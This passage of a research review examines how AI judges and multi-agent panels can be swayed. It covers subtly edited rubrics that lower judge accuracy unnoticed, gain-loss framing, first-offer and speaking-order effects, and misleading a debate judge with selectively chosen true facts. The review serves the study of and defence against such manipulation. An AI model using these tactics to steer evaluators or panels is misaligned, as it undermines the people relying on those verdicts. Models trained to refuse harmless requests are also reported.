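| Helpfulness, "Real" set | 72.8%, 73.2% | 61.9%, 52.4% |
| Helpfulness, "Creative" set | 72.8%, 72.1% | 59.1%, 54.5% |
| Harmlessness, RMB set | 68.6%, 70.6% | 82.6%, 54.7% |
| Harmlessness, SafeRLHF set | 67.4%, 69.1% | 69.8%, 62.7% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so in two or three of these cases the edits removed most of the judge's advantage over chance. The benchmark scores did not reveal this loss, and in three of the four cases the edited rubric scored slightly higher.

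Reading the rubrics wouldn't have helped much either, because in blind comparisons both human readers and language models tended to prefer the edited rubric to the original. Ding and colleagues' examples show why. One edited rubric favours shorter answers, and another favours not engaging with a risky request. Brevity and caution are both reasonable goals, but the problem is how much weight they get relative to completeness and usefulness, as with accuracy and cost in the hospital's choice.

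Rewriting a rubric can reduce accuracy even when the editor isn't trying to change the verdicts. Ding and colleagues also tested rubrics rewritten without any feedback on performance. On the "Real" questions, one of these lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, about half as much as the deliberate edits did. On the RMB questions, accuracy fell by 2.4 points, compared with 27.9 for the deliberate edits. So if a new rubric shifts the verdicts, a developer can't assume that somebody intended it, although a very large shift is more suspicious.

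The edits also affected other judges. The rubric that lowered Qwen3-14B's score by 27.9 points, used unchanged, lowered Gemma-3-27B's by about 22 and DeepSeek-V3's by about 19. This makes it harder for a panel to cancel out errors by mixing models. When three judges voted, the loss on the RMB questions shrank only from 27.9 to 25.7 points. Showing the judge a few correctly decided examples reduced it to 25.3. Checking the rubric on an additional benchmark made no difference on the RMB questions but cut the loss on the "Real" questions from 9.5 to 4.3 points.

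Developers also use model judges to produce training data, training a model to prefer the answers the judge picked. Ding and colleagues did this with two small models, training each once with the original rubric and once with the edited one. For one of the models, they had another model compare the two versions' answers. When they trained and tested on the target questions, the version trained with the edited rubric won 40% of comparisons on helpfulness and 42% on harmlessness, where 50% would mean no difference. It learned the judge's preferences, giving one-word answers to questions that needed a sentence of explanation, or refusing harmless requests.

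The training effect appeared even when the model was trained only on the benchmark questions, where the judge's accuracy had barely changed. The version trained with the edited rubric won 43% of comparisons on helpfulness and 34% on harmlessness. A judge can make the same number of correct choices under two rubrics but get different questions right, and a model trained on those choices learns from the differences.

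These figures are averages over many cases, so they don't show that an agenda-setter can pick the winner of a particular decision by editing a rubric. The editing process also used sample questions from the target set, so the results apply best to someone who knows roughly what the judge will see. An agent on a panel usually knows this because it can see the options.

### Judges that ignore the criterion

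Another experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a test in which clinicians write criteria for answers to health questions. A model judge decided whether an answer met one criterion. The researchers then reversed the criterion's meaning and asked again about the same answer. A judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict, but this judge did so for 16.8% of answers by one model and 32.2% of answers by another.

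The judge did little better when the criterion stayed the same and the answer changed. Each of 493 pairs had one answer written to meet the criterion and one written to violate it, and the judge correctly changed its verdict in only 37.7% of them.

Even a perfect judge might not reach 100% on the reversal test, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its reverse. For example, an answer that never mentions doctors fails both "advises the patient to see a doctor today" and "advises the patient not to see a doctor today". The judge was also a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria, which were only spot-checked by hand. Stronger judges would probably do better. Still, cases like the doctor example would have to be very common to explain results this low.

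Subtle edits to a rubric and complete reversals of a criterion changed similar shares of the judge's verdicts, something like a tenth to a third in both experiments. A judge that chooses between two answers can lose 9.5 points of accuracy only if at least 9.5% of its choices change, and 27.9 points only if at least 27.9% change. That is a large effect for an edit that is supposed to keep the criteria the same, but a very small one for an edit that reverses a criterion.

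The tasks also differ. Ding's judge chose between two answers, and a slight change of emphasis can reverse that choice when the answers are close in quality. Bagaria's judge gave each answer a yes or no, and a slight change may not matter if the answer seems clearly good or clearly bad. A judge could easily respond to a rubric's tone and emphasis while paying too little attention to what it literally requires.

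Bagaria and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria without the answers, and it did better than chance. Some of that accuracy is to be expected, because demanding criteria are harder to meet and a program can learn which ones are demanding. But combined with the reversal test, the result suggests that the judge sometimes reacted to how a criterion sounded.

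Together, these problems are worse for a panel than either alone, because an honest member who corrects a badly written criterion may get the same verdict as before, while someone who changes the emphasis may get a different one. A developer can check for both problems by running the judge on real cases with the original rubric, a reworded version and a reversed version. The verdicts should stay the same with the reworded rubric and mostly change with the reversed one.

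The instructions around the rubric can also change the verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompts that were meant to be equivalent. One told the model it was an impartial judge, and the other asked it to be a fair and unbiased evaluator and gave it step-by-step instructions. The judge's usual preference changed on several of the ten questions, each run 20 times. Ten questions is a very small test, and adding steps is more than a change of wording, but a developer might make the same edit without rerunning any evaluations.

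### Two kinds of frame

A frame is one of several ways to describe the same facts or choice. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes between frames that are logically equivalent and frames that emphasise different considerations. A policy that leads to 95% employment also leads to 5% unemployment, so a person who supports it under one description and opposes it under the other is being inconsistent. A rally by a hate group raises questions of both free speech and public safety, and whether people support the right to hold it may depend on which concern they hear more about, without anyone making a logical mistake.

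Emphasis frames work much like weights. An agent that calls the hospital's choice "a patient safety decision" is in effect asking the panel to give accuracy more weight than cost, without stating a number that anyone could dispute. Most experiments on language models use equivalent frames, which are easier to study because switching between them shouldn't change the answer.

In the classic example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that threatened 600 lives. The first would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die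 for certain, and under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of that group chose the certain option.

### Gains and losses in language models

Many language models behave the same way. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models similar choices about an outbreak, a reserve fund, storm damage and a wildfire, each worded both as a gain and as a loss. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning. All six chose the safe option less often when the wording stressed losses, by 27 to 79 percentage points.

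The size of the gap also depended on the exact wording. One model's gap varied by 50 points across paraphrases with the same numbers and frame. Some pairs also may not be perfectly equivalent. "200 people are saved" doesn't state what happens to the other 400, so a careful reader might treat it differently from "400 people will die."

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested a task closer to what a panel might do. They wrote 240 scenarios in which someone faces a serious choice about health, money, work or education, or legal rights. The models read either the chance that an action would succeed (such as 60%) or the chance that it would fail (40%), then advised for it, advised against it, or said they were uncertain. Across seven models, changing the wording changed the advice in 32.4% of cases. In a follow-up with three of the models, the advice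 changed in only about 7% of cases when the same wording was repeated.

Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63% of cases. Nearly all the changes involved the answer "uncertain". The most common was from "uncertain" under the success wording to "no" under the failure wording, followed by a change from "yes" to "uncertain". These smaller changes can still alter the result of a vote. Suppose five agents decide on a treatment and three must vote yes. The treatment passes if three say yes and two are uncertain, but not if the failure wording makes one of the three uncertain.

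A larger panel doesn't necessarily cancel out the effect of wording, because the wording pushes every member in the same direction. Suppose five agents each independently pick the safe option 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. A majority picks it 68% of the time under the first wording and 32% under the second, so voting widens the gap from 20 percentage points to more than 36.

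Framing can also affect how models treat different groups of people. *DeFrame* (2026) tested models for social bias with positive and negative versions of the same questions. On one set of decisions about people, the positive wording tended to produce more favourable decisions for minority groups, and the negative wording weakened this tendency. The pattern was different on other tests, so no single wording is safe to recommend. The differences were generally smaller in larger models.

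A question can also influence a model by mentioning a particular answer. *FramingQA* (2026) compares questions about the same fact that name either the correct answer or a wrong one, and finds that models answer inconsistently. If a panel is comparing two services and Y is cheaper, asking "is X the cheaper service?" instead of "is Y the cheaper service?" may lead some models to argue from a false assumption.

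### Does reasoning protect a model?

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between pairs of gambles and found that the models fell into two groups. Models trained to reason, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly chose the gamble with the higher expected payoff, and switching between gains and losses hardly affected them. Conversational models were much more sensitive to the switch, and more sensitive than the 360 people who took the same test. Ge and colleagues compared related versions of openly available models and traced the difference mainly to training in mathematical reasoning.

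But Zhang and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its advice changed in 32.6% of cases. GPT-5, another reasoning model, changed its advice in 33.4%, about as often as the average for all seven models.

The most likely explanation is that the tasks were different. A model that calculates the expected value of a gamble with stated payoffs will usually get the same answer however the gamble is described. Most of Zhang's scenarios didn't specify how much each outcome mattered to the person asking, so the model had to make an assumption, which the wording could influence.

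It's also not clear that Ge and colleagues tested equivalent wording. Their consistency score is highest when a model that picks one gamble for gains picks the other for losses. That makes sense if the losses are real, because the gamble that wins more on average then loses more on average. But if the two versions described the same outcome, a consistent model would choose the same option both times. So their result probably shows that reasoning models calculate well with both gains and losses, but it doesn't show that they will ignore the difference between "60% succeed" and "40% fail" when someone asks them for advice.

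Using reasoning models should give a panel some protection against shifts in criteria or wording when the task is arithmetic, but less when the panel has to weigh a small chance of serious harm against a likely benefit. People often convene panels to make that kind of judgment.

### Stating both sides of a probability

The simplest and most effective remedy in these experiments was to state both probabilities. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the scenarios in a standard form that always gave, for example, a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure. In a test on 32 scenarios with three models, this reduced changes in advice from 34.2% to 6.7% of cases, about the same as the variation between repeated runs of one wording.

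Telling the models to watch out for framing worked less well. When instructed to identify both probabilities and base their advice on them, the models still changed their advice in 22.8% of cases. It seems better to fix the description than to ask the agents to ignore its framing, and a program can fix it before the discussion starts.

Zhang and colleagues point out that consistent advice isn't necessarily good advice. A model could recommend the wrong treatment under every wording. The method also needs a number with a clear complement. There is no standard way to give "both sides" of a patient safety decision, because the phrase "patient safety" leaves out many things, including cost.

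Giving models more information is a less reliable remedy. Chandramouli and Gernand let their models read up to four information cards about the options before choosing. This usually narrowed the gap between the wordings, from 62 points to 4 for GPT-4.1. But GPT-4o-mini's gap was 60 points without cards, 36 with two and 66 with four. Most of the cards also gave reasons against the gamble, so some models may have moved to the safe option because of what the cards said, while remaining just as sensitive to wording.

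### Rival frames and mixed discussion

Research on humans suggests that another defence is to let people hear the other frame. In most framing experiments, each person reads only one description before answering. This rarely happens in politics, because opponents describe the same issue in their own terms.

In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), Druckman reused several classic problems that can be described in two equivalent ways. Some participants read both descriptions, and others discussed the problem in groups. Framing strongly affected people who read one description and answered alone. The effect was much weaker and sometimes disappeared among people who read both descriptions or talked with others who had read the opposite one. Discussion reduced the effect less when everyone in the group had read the same description.

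Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault found something similar with emphasis frames in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004). The issues included government help for the poor and a rally by an extremist group. People who heard only one side's frame moved towards that side, while those who heard both tended to choose the position that fitted their existing values.

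These are strong reasons not to assume that whoever speaks first about "patient safety" has won the argument, but they apply less well to an ordinary AI panel. Five copies of a model given the same prompt resemble Druckman's groups in which everyone had read the same description. They can talk for many rounds without mentioning the alternative description. A designer could give half the agents the success wording and half the failure wording to create the kind of mixed group that did better, but whether language models benefit from such a discussion as people do would still be worth testing.

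Competition also doesn't guarantee that the better-founded frame wins. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and Druckman tested combinations of frames on urban growth and an extremist rally. A frame's strength mattered more than how often people heard it, so repeating a weak frame won't do much against a strong one. But a frame is strong if the audience finds it persuasive, even if it isn't the most relevant one. An agent that picks the consideration its audience cares about most could therefore beat a rival whose point is duller but more important, while saying only true things. Choosing which true evidence to present raises the same problem.

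Two rival frames can also leave out the same thing. One agent may describe the hospital's choice as a matter of safety and another as a matter of cost, and the panel may weigh the two fairly without anyone asking where the recordings of patients will be stored. Sniderman and Theriault's participants also had their own values to rely on, whereas an AI panel is supposed to decide by the hospital's values. If nobody has told the agents what those are, hearing both frames gives them more to consider but no basis for choosing between them.

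## Does it matter which option or speaker comes first?

After a panel has agreed on its question, options and criteria, it still has to read the options and hear its members in some order. The order of votes can decide the winner by eliminating options before the group has compared them with the rest. Even when nothing is eliminated, order may affect what each member thinks of the options.

Suppose a hospital asks a panel of AI agents to choose among three software suppliers. The agents' prompt has to list the suppliers in some order, their offers may arrive at different times, and one agent has to speak first. Each of these orders could favour one supplier, but for different reasons.

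If the right answers in a model's training data often came first or were labelled A, the model may favour that position or letter when it is unsure. The order in which offers arrive can matter for a different reason, because an agent that has received one offer must decide whether to wait for more. If it accepts the first offer that is good enough, which economists call satisficing, it never compares that offer with later ones. In a discussion, later speakers read the first speaker's answer before giving their own. They may start from that answer and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring, or they may just go along with it.

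### Places in a list

In 2023 and 2024, researchers reported large position effects in language models. Chujie Zheng and colleagues found that models answering multiple-choice questions favoured particular letters, and that this affected their answers more than the positions of the options did. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the AlpacaEval judge whose verdicts often changed when the answers were swapped, dates from that period.

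Newer models show much less position bias on short and medium-length lists. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, showed 13 models the titles of 48 new AI-generated songs. Each agent was given an invented age, country and taste in music, then chose four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. In one version, 1,440 agents per model each saw the titles in a random order and knew nothing about other agents' choices. Without position bias, each place in the list should get about one choice in 48, and most models came close to that. Only two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, modestly preferred titles near the top.

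In an experiment published in 2006, people who chose from a list of 48 songs favoured those at the top much more strongly. Hashemi and colleagues think people found going through all 48 titles too much effort. The comparison is rough, because the people listened to recordings and could choose how many songs to try.

The agents' musical tastes gave them reasons to prefer some titles, which might have hidden a slight preference for certain positions. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by showing models three identical businesses. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, chose the third restaurant 57% of the time and the third contractor 67% of the time.

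Order could still affect individual answers even if a model's choices are spread evenly across list positions, because the model could favour the top of the list on some questions and the bottom on others. But an agenda-setter who doesn't know which end the model will favour can't use the order to help a particular option.

### Very long lists

The bias towards early options can return when a model has to compare very many options. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models between 5 and 160 options, only one of them correct. One task was to diagnose patients from hospital records. Accuracy fell as the lists grew, and with 80 options, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini chose options near the top far too often. The pattern remained when the researchers reversed the numbering, so the models weren't just favouring low numbers.

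To see how this happens, Lin and colleagues found the wrong option that Llama-3.1-8B chose when the right answer was missing, then inserted the right answer at different places in the list. The later it appeared, the more often the model kept choosing that wrong option. Prompt length alone doesn't explain this. Adding thousands of words of irrelevant text lowered the same model's accuracy on diagnosis by at most 8.5 percentage points, and slightly raised it on a test of general questions.

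These results don't necessarily conflict with the song experiment. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini are small, like the two models that preferred songs near the top. Picking four appealing titles is also easier than finding the one correct diagnosis among 80. Lin and colleagues found that a strong commercial model also became less accurate with long lists, but the detailed evidence of a bias towards early options comes from small models. It is still unknown whether the best current models have the same weakness with 100 or more options.

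Two remedies each raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points with 160 options. One was to divide the options into small groups and then compare the winners. The other was to ask the model several times with the options in different orders and combine its answers. Asking the model to reason step by step also improved accuracy, but it did little to reduce the bias towards options listed early.

Both remedies need more computation. Dividing the options into groups also lets whoever draws up the groups influence the winner if the model's preferences form a cycle, because it works like a knockout tournament. Shuffling the whole list avoids this.

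### Offers that arrive one at a time

Bansal and colleagues' list of identical businesses was part of a larger experiment that simulated a market. In it, AI assistants buy things for customers from AI agents representing businesses. A customer might want a certain dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The assistant searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one of the offers. Its instructions are to meet all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

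Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time in some tests. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors, where it accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. Many acceptance rates for second and third offers were between 0% and 7%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the figure was 4.5 for GPT-4.1 with contractors.

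Accepting the first offer to arrive is a different problem from position bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no preference for any position in a list of three businesses, yet in some tests it always took the first offer. It seems able to compare options fairly when it sees them together, but it often accepts one before it has seen the others.

Accepting the first offer isn't always a mistake. The customer loses nothing if the offers are equally good, and an assistant can't be sure that a better one is coming. When the researchers supplied the three businesses that best matched each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got results close to the best possible.

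The habit does more harm when many of the businesses are a poor match. In the restaurant market, increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced the total benefit to customers by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that early offers from unsuitable businesses contributed to the loss. The longer list may also have made it harder for some models to choose which businesses to contact, so the whole loss can't be attributed to the habit.

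An AI panel would have the same weakness if its coordinator accepted the first workable answer. An agent that ran on a faster model or wrote shorter answers would then have an advantage unrelated to quality. The coordinator could instead hold all the answers until a deadline and present them together. The list results suggest that this would remove much of the advantage, but someone should test it before relying on it.

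### Speaking first

In a discussion, the first speaker can also change what everyone else says. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) studied panels of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and a majority of their final answers decided the result. They tested ten pairs of models on 798 multiple-choice questions, with the stronger model speaking either first or last.

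They measured influence by first asking each model for its answer on its own. They then looked at questions where the two models disagreed and the panel ended up with one of their original answers, which was about 45% of the total. The stronger model's influence is the share of these questions on which the panel chose its answer:

| Order | Stronger model's influence | Panel's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
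| Stronger model first | 79.8% | 68.8% |
| Stronger model last | 58.8% | 66.4% |

In either order, the panel did better than the stronger model alone, which scored 62.3%. The weaker model scored 41.3% alone. Speaking order had a large effect on whose answer won but only a small effect on accuracy. The difference was 21 points on 45% of the questions, so order determined which model's answer won on nearly one question in ten. Presumably both answers were wrong on some of those questions, and the weaker model was right on others. Influence matters more than accuracy to a manipulator, because it wants its own answer to win whether or not that answer is correct.

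The experiment doesn't isolate the advantage of going first. When the stronger model spoke last, it faced two copies of the same weaker model, which had often already agreed with each other. It may have given way partly because it was outnumbered and partly because it spoke last. A panel of three different models might show a smaller effect.

Xu and colleagues also tried to help the stronger model when it spoke last by instructing it to be less agreeable and less accommodating of other agents' views. Its influence rose by 9.6 points, a little under half of what it had lost by speaking last, and the panel's accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Making the stronger model more agreeable reduced its influence by 11.1 points and the panel's accuracy by 5.1.

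Stubbornness helps only if the stronger model has it. Giving the less agreeable personality to the weaker agents instead lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Making the stronger model stubborn and the weaker ones agreeable gave the stronger model more influence than stubbornness alone, but accuracy was slightly lower, probably because the weaker agents sometimes had something useful to add. Letting the stronger model speak first worked better than any of the personality prompts. Both approaches require the designer to know which model is stronger on the question being debated.

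Speaking first is also different from appearing first in a transcript. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and others (2026) in which agents wrote their views independently, and the researchers changed only the order in which other agents read them. Views that appeared later had more influence. So the first speaker's advantage probably comes from shaping what later speakers write, not from being read first.

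### Early choices without a discussion

Earlier agents can influence later ones even if they never exchange messages. In another part of the song experiment, each agent could see how many recommendations each song had received from earlier agents. For each model, Hashemi and colleagues ran eight separate groups of 720 agents this way. The titles still appeared in a random order, so no song benefited from its place in the list.

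For 12 of the 13 models, all except GPT-5, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity among agents who saw no counts did. In the 2006 experiment with people, when the songs weren't sorted by popularity, early choices predicted later popularity much less accurately than the songs' own appeal did.

The effect of an early lead is probably a better guide to the risk in a panel than the list results are. The same models that read a list of 48 titles evenly were easily swayed by which songs had an early lead. More capable models generally followed the counts less, although even GPT-5's choices differed clearly from those it made without the counts. The choice of songs had no correct answer, so an agent had little reason to trust its own judgment over everyone else's.

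### A task where going first made little difference

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that schedule meetings for people. Each of five agents had a private calendar, and groups of three had to agree on a time for each meeting. Agents incurred a penalty for moving an existing commitment. The researchers compared each agent's penalty with its penalty in the best possible schedule.

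The average excess cost was 1.84 for the agent that spoke first and 1.86 for the others. This difference was not significant in a paired test, nor was it significant for any of the seven models individually. First speakers revealed more private information about their calendars, probably because they had to suggest times before they knew how much the others would reveal.

This result may differ from the debate experiment's because a calendar limits what an agent can agree to. If the first speaker suggests Tuesday at ten and another agent has a fixed appointment then, anchoring can't make that time work. But Zou and colleagues measured who was inconvenienced, not whose suggestion won, so the first speaker may often have chosen the time without reducing its own inconvenience. The estimates for individual models also varied widely, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect.

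### When the author of a ballot also votes

Researchers can use human voting data to compare the effect of an option's place in a list with the effect of a visible early opinion. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) studies online organisations that have no managers and let members vote on proposals, usually with voting power in proportion to the digital tokens they hold. Whoever writes a proposal chooses the options, their wording and their order, and can also vote. By default, everyone can see who wrote the proposal, how each member has voted and the running total.

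The data cover 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes between 2020 and 2023. The first option on the ballot received 70% of the voting power on average, which looks like an enormous position effect. But the first option was often also the one that approved the proposal and the one the author voted for. Balietti and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature mattered when the others stayed the same:

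| Feature of an option | Difference in its share of voting power |
|---|---|
| The author voted for it | 58.8 percentage points |
| It approved the proposal | 27.1 percentage points |
| It came first instead of second | 7.7 percentage points |

Part of the author's advantage comes from the author's own votes. Among proposals where both the author and other members voted, the advantage was 45.6 points. It fell to 29.7 when the researchers removed the author's votes, so about two-thirds of it came from other members. The remaining advantage was 42.4 points when the author's choice came first on the ballot and 17.6 when it didn't. List position may therefore matter mostly because it makes the author's preference more prominent.

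Balietti and colleagues checked whether proposal authors were simply voting for options that were already winning. Across 24,191 proposals with at least ten voters, the author voted first in 54% of cases and before half of the other voters in 84%. In the typical case, nobody else had cast any voting power when the author voted.

This makes it unlikely that most authors were following the count, but it doesn't prove that voters were following the author. Members often discuss a proposal in a forum before the ballot, so the author may already know what they want and may drop proposals that look likely to fail. Balietti and colleagues describe their results only as associations. The author's advantage was smaller in the largest financial organisations, at 27 to 33 points, which fits the idea that people rely on the author more when they have less reason to study a proposal themselves.

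These figures also don't capture all of the ballot author's power. The study compares only options that were on the ballot, so it can't show how the vote would have gone if the author had left one off or if someone else had written the choices.

### Which effects remain large

List position matters much less in the larger recent models, at least with up to about 50 options. It is still a concern with small models, and perhaps with very long lists.

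The preference for the first offer was the largest effect that researchers measured in AI agents, but they tested models from 2025 and earlier. Newer models may be more likely to wait for later offers, so anyone building a system that receives offers one at a time should test for this preference directly.

Speaking order still had a large effect on whose answer won in the September 2026 debate experiment, whose models included Gemini 3 Flash. The song results suggest that better models will follow earlier answers less, but not that the problem will disappear. For most panels, controlling who answers first and who sees that answer probably matters more than which option is at the top of a short list.

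## Can a participant mislead a group by saying only true things?

An agent can push a group towards the wrong verdict without lying or changing the agenda. Suppose a hospital's panel is considering a transcription service that made no mistakes in last month's test, which used only clear recordings. An agent that favours the service could report the perfect score and omit that the recordings were all clear. Or it could mention this once, after several sentences about the score. If everyone already knows, it could argue that it doesn't matter because most of the hospital's doctors speak clearly. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct in any of these cases, as long as most of the doctors do speak clearly.

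A participant can mislead a group with true statements through selection, emphasis or interpretation. Emphasis often changes the criteria the group uses to judge the options, much as a small edit to a rubric does. Selection and interpretation change what members believe about the options, so they can work even when the group has fixed its criteria in advance.

### Debates in which nobody lies

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, worked out when a debate leads to the truth if both sides can reveal only true facts. In their model, two AI debaters know everything about the world. Each gives a numerical answer to a question, then they take turns revealing one fact at a time. The judge starts with accurate probabilities, hears N facts from each side, and updates correctly after each one. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate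 wins. The model leaves out lies because an opponent could point out a false claim and the judge could check it.

If the answer depends on no more than N facts, the debate always reaches the truth, because the honest debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact itself.

If the answer depends on even one more fact than a debater has turns to prove, the result can be as wrong as possible. Suppose a software release is safe only if four unrelated conditions hold, and each debater has three turns. All four hold, but the judge initially gave each only a 10% chance. The debater arguing that the release is safe proves three of them, and the opponent talks about something other than the fourth. The judge then puts the chance that the release is safe at 10%, because the fourth condition is still unknown. If the judge had initially thought the fourth condition almost impossible, it would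 end up almost certain that the release was unsafe.

Kovařík and Carey describe two other kinds of question for which debate works badly. In one, each new fact can reverse the answer, like a contract in which every exception has its own exception. The judge may then side with whoever spoke last, or learn nothing until the final fact comes out. In the other, a debater can stall. For example, it might reveal that a supplier leaked some files last year, which forces its opponent to use a turn explaining that the files contained only test data. Both statements are true and together they leave the judge's view unchanged, but the honest debater may have needed that turn for something else.

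### Seven facts against three

In a simple case of the model, there are ten facts, each a separate piece of evidence about a proposal, with seven for it and three against. Before the debate, the judge thinks the proposal is equally likely to be good or bad. Each fact in favour doubles the odds that the proposal is good, and each fact against halves them. A side that runs out of useful facts fills its remaining turns with irrelevant ones.

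| Turns for each side | Facts for | Facts against | Odds that the proposal is good | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

With three turns each, the judge sees a balanced case, although all the evidence together would make it 94% confident in the proposal. Kovařík and Carey show that the error in a debate like this depends on the difference between the evidence each side leaves out. Here, the side for the proposal leaves out four facts and the side against it leaves out none.

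The judge can also reach the wrong conclusion. If each fact against the proposal is stronger and cuts the odds to a third, the full evidence still gives an estimate of 83%, but the judge's estimate after three facts from each side is only 23%. A panel with one biased agent and no opponent does even worse. If the judge in the original example hears only the three facts against, its estimate falls to 11%.

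Kovařík and Carey assume that the judge treats the facts as if nobody had picked them. A more suspicious judge would not do much better, because it would see three facts on each side whether the full count was seven to three, five to five or three to seven. If it knows that there are ten facts and that both sides start with their strongest, it can at least work out that the right estimate lies between 6% and 94%, since each of the four missing facts could double or halve the odds.

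Kovařík and Carey also suggest that if a debater does much better by speaking last, the debate is probably far from the truth. But the ten-fact debate would pass this check, since the judge hears the same six facts in either order.

A longer debate would solve the problem here, though in some cases not a much longer one. Kovařík and Carey prove that the possible error shrinks steadily with more turns if each fact can matter at most half as much as the one before. Another remedy is to allow broader claims. If a debater says that seven of the ten facts support the proposal, its opponent has to accept the count or dispute it, and the judge can check the facts they disagree about. Cross-examination might bring out the same information. Kovařík and Carey think broader claims are critical to the success of AI debate, but their model doesn't include them.

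### Interpreting facts that everyone has

Giving the group all ten facts would stop a participant from choosing which ones to share, but the participant could still influence what people conclude from them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study a persuader who can't hide or change any data and can only suggest how to read it. Of the interpretations they hear, listeners adopt the one that makes the known facts most probable, given their prior beliefs.

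In an example from Schwartzstein and Sunderam, an investor wants to know whether an entrepreneur's sixth start-up will succeed. The first two failed and the next three succeeded. Before seeing this record, the investor thought every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. The true success rate is the same for all the start-ups, and an investor who assumes this will give the sixth a 57% chance of success. A persuader who wants the investor to invest says that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three start-ups count. This raises the investor's estimate to 80%.

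The false story also fits the record better. With one success rate throughout, the probability of exactly this sequence is 1.7%. With one rate for the first two start-ups and a different one for the rest, it is 8.3%, about five times as high, because a low rate can account for the failures and a high one for the successes, whereas a single rate has to account for both. An investor who picks the better-fitting story will choose the false one, even if someone has told her the true one.

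Listeners are easiest to mislead when chance plays a large part in the results, because the true explanation then fits any particular record poorly. More data doesn't necessarily help, since a longer record gives the persuader more points at which to claim that something changed.

The persuader's power is limited, though, because the better a story fits the facts, the less it can change people's minds. People have no reason to change a belief over facts they should have expected. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example, nobody could use one successful free throw to convince people that a basketball player is the next LeBron James. If only players that good made free throws, successful free throws would be extremely rare, and everyone knows they are common.

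This trade-off also explains what happens when persuaders compete. Suppose a rival wants to stop the investment. He says that the first two start-ups met a recession and the last three a boom, so anyone running them would have had the same results. If the investor accepts this as possible, the rival's story fits the record perfectly, because it makes those results inevitable. But then the record tells her nothing about the entrepreneur, so she returns to her original estimate of 50%.

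Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition tends to push persuaders towards stories that fit the facts too well, so listeners learn too little from those facts. Even a persuader who wants people to believe the truth may do better with a false story that leads to the right belief, because a rival could beat the true story with one that fits better. Adding an opponent to a panel may therefore stop one agent from moving it far, but it can also leave the panel with whatever it believed before it saw any evidence, which is a poor result if the evidence was good.

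The listeners in the model are probably too passive to represent a panel of language models. They can't come up with their own interpretations, and they don't take into account that the persuader saw the facts before choosing a story. A language model can easily produce several rival interpretations if asked. But Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results hold in versions where listeners are more sceptical of biased persuaders or average several stories instead of choosing one. They also find that a persuader facing several listeners does better by sending each a separate private message, so a panel whose members all read the same transcript should be somewhat safer.

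A panel could also ask its members to say how they will interpret the evidence before they see it. That would rule out the turning point in the start-up example, which the persuader chose only after seeing the results, but it wouldn't rule out persuasion altogether. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina studies a persuader who has to offer interpretations without knowing what the listener will observe, but can offer more than one. Before a trial of the transcription service, for example, an agent could offer one interpretation in which a good result proves the service works, and another in which a bad result only means that staff need training.

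Competition among people who supply both facts and interpretations can also improve information without eliminating false beliefs. *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2024) models media firms that attract audiences by giving them hope. A single firm serving similar consumers combines slanted good news with a false story in which results depend only on people's own actions. With competing firms and more varied consumers, some people get complete information and the true story, while others adopt a false story in which their actions make no difference. This setting differs from a panel that has to reach one verdict, but it could describe agents trained to win users' approval.

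### An experiment with true fragments

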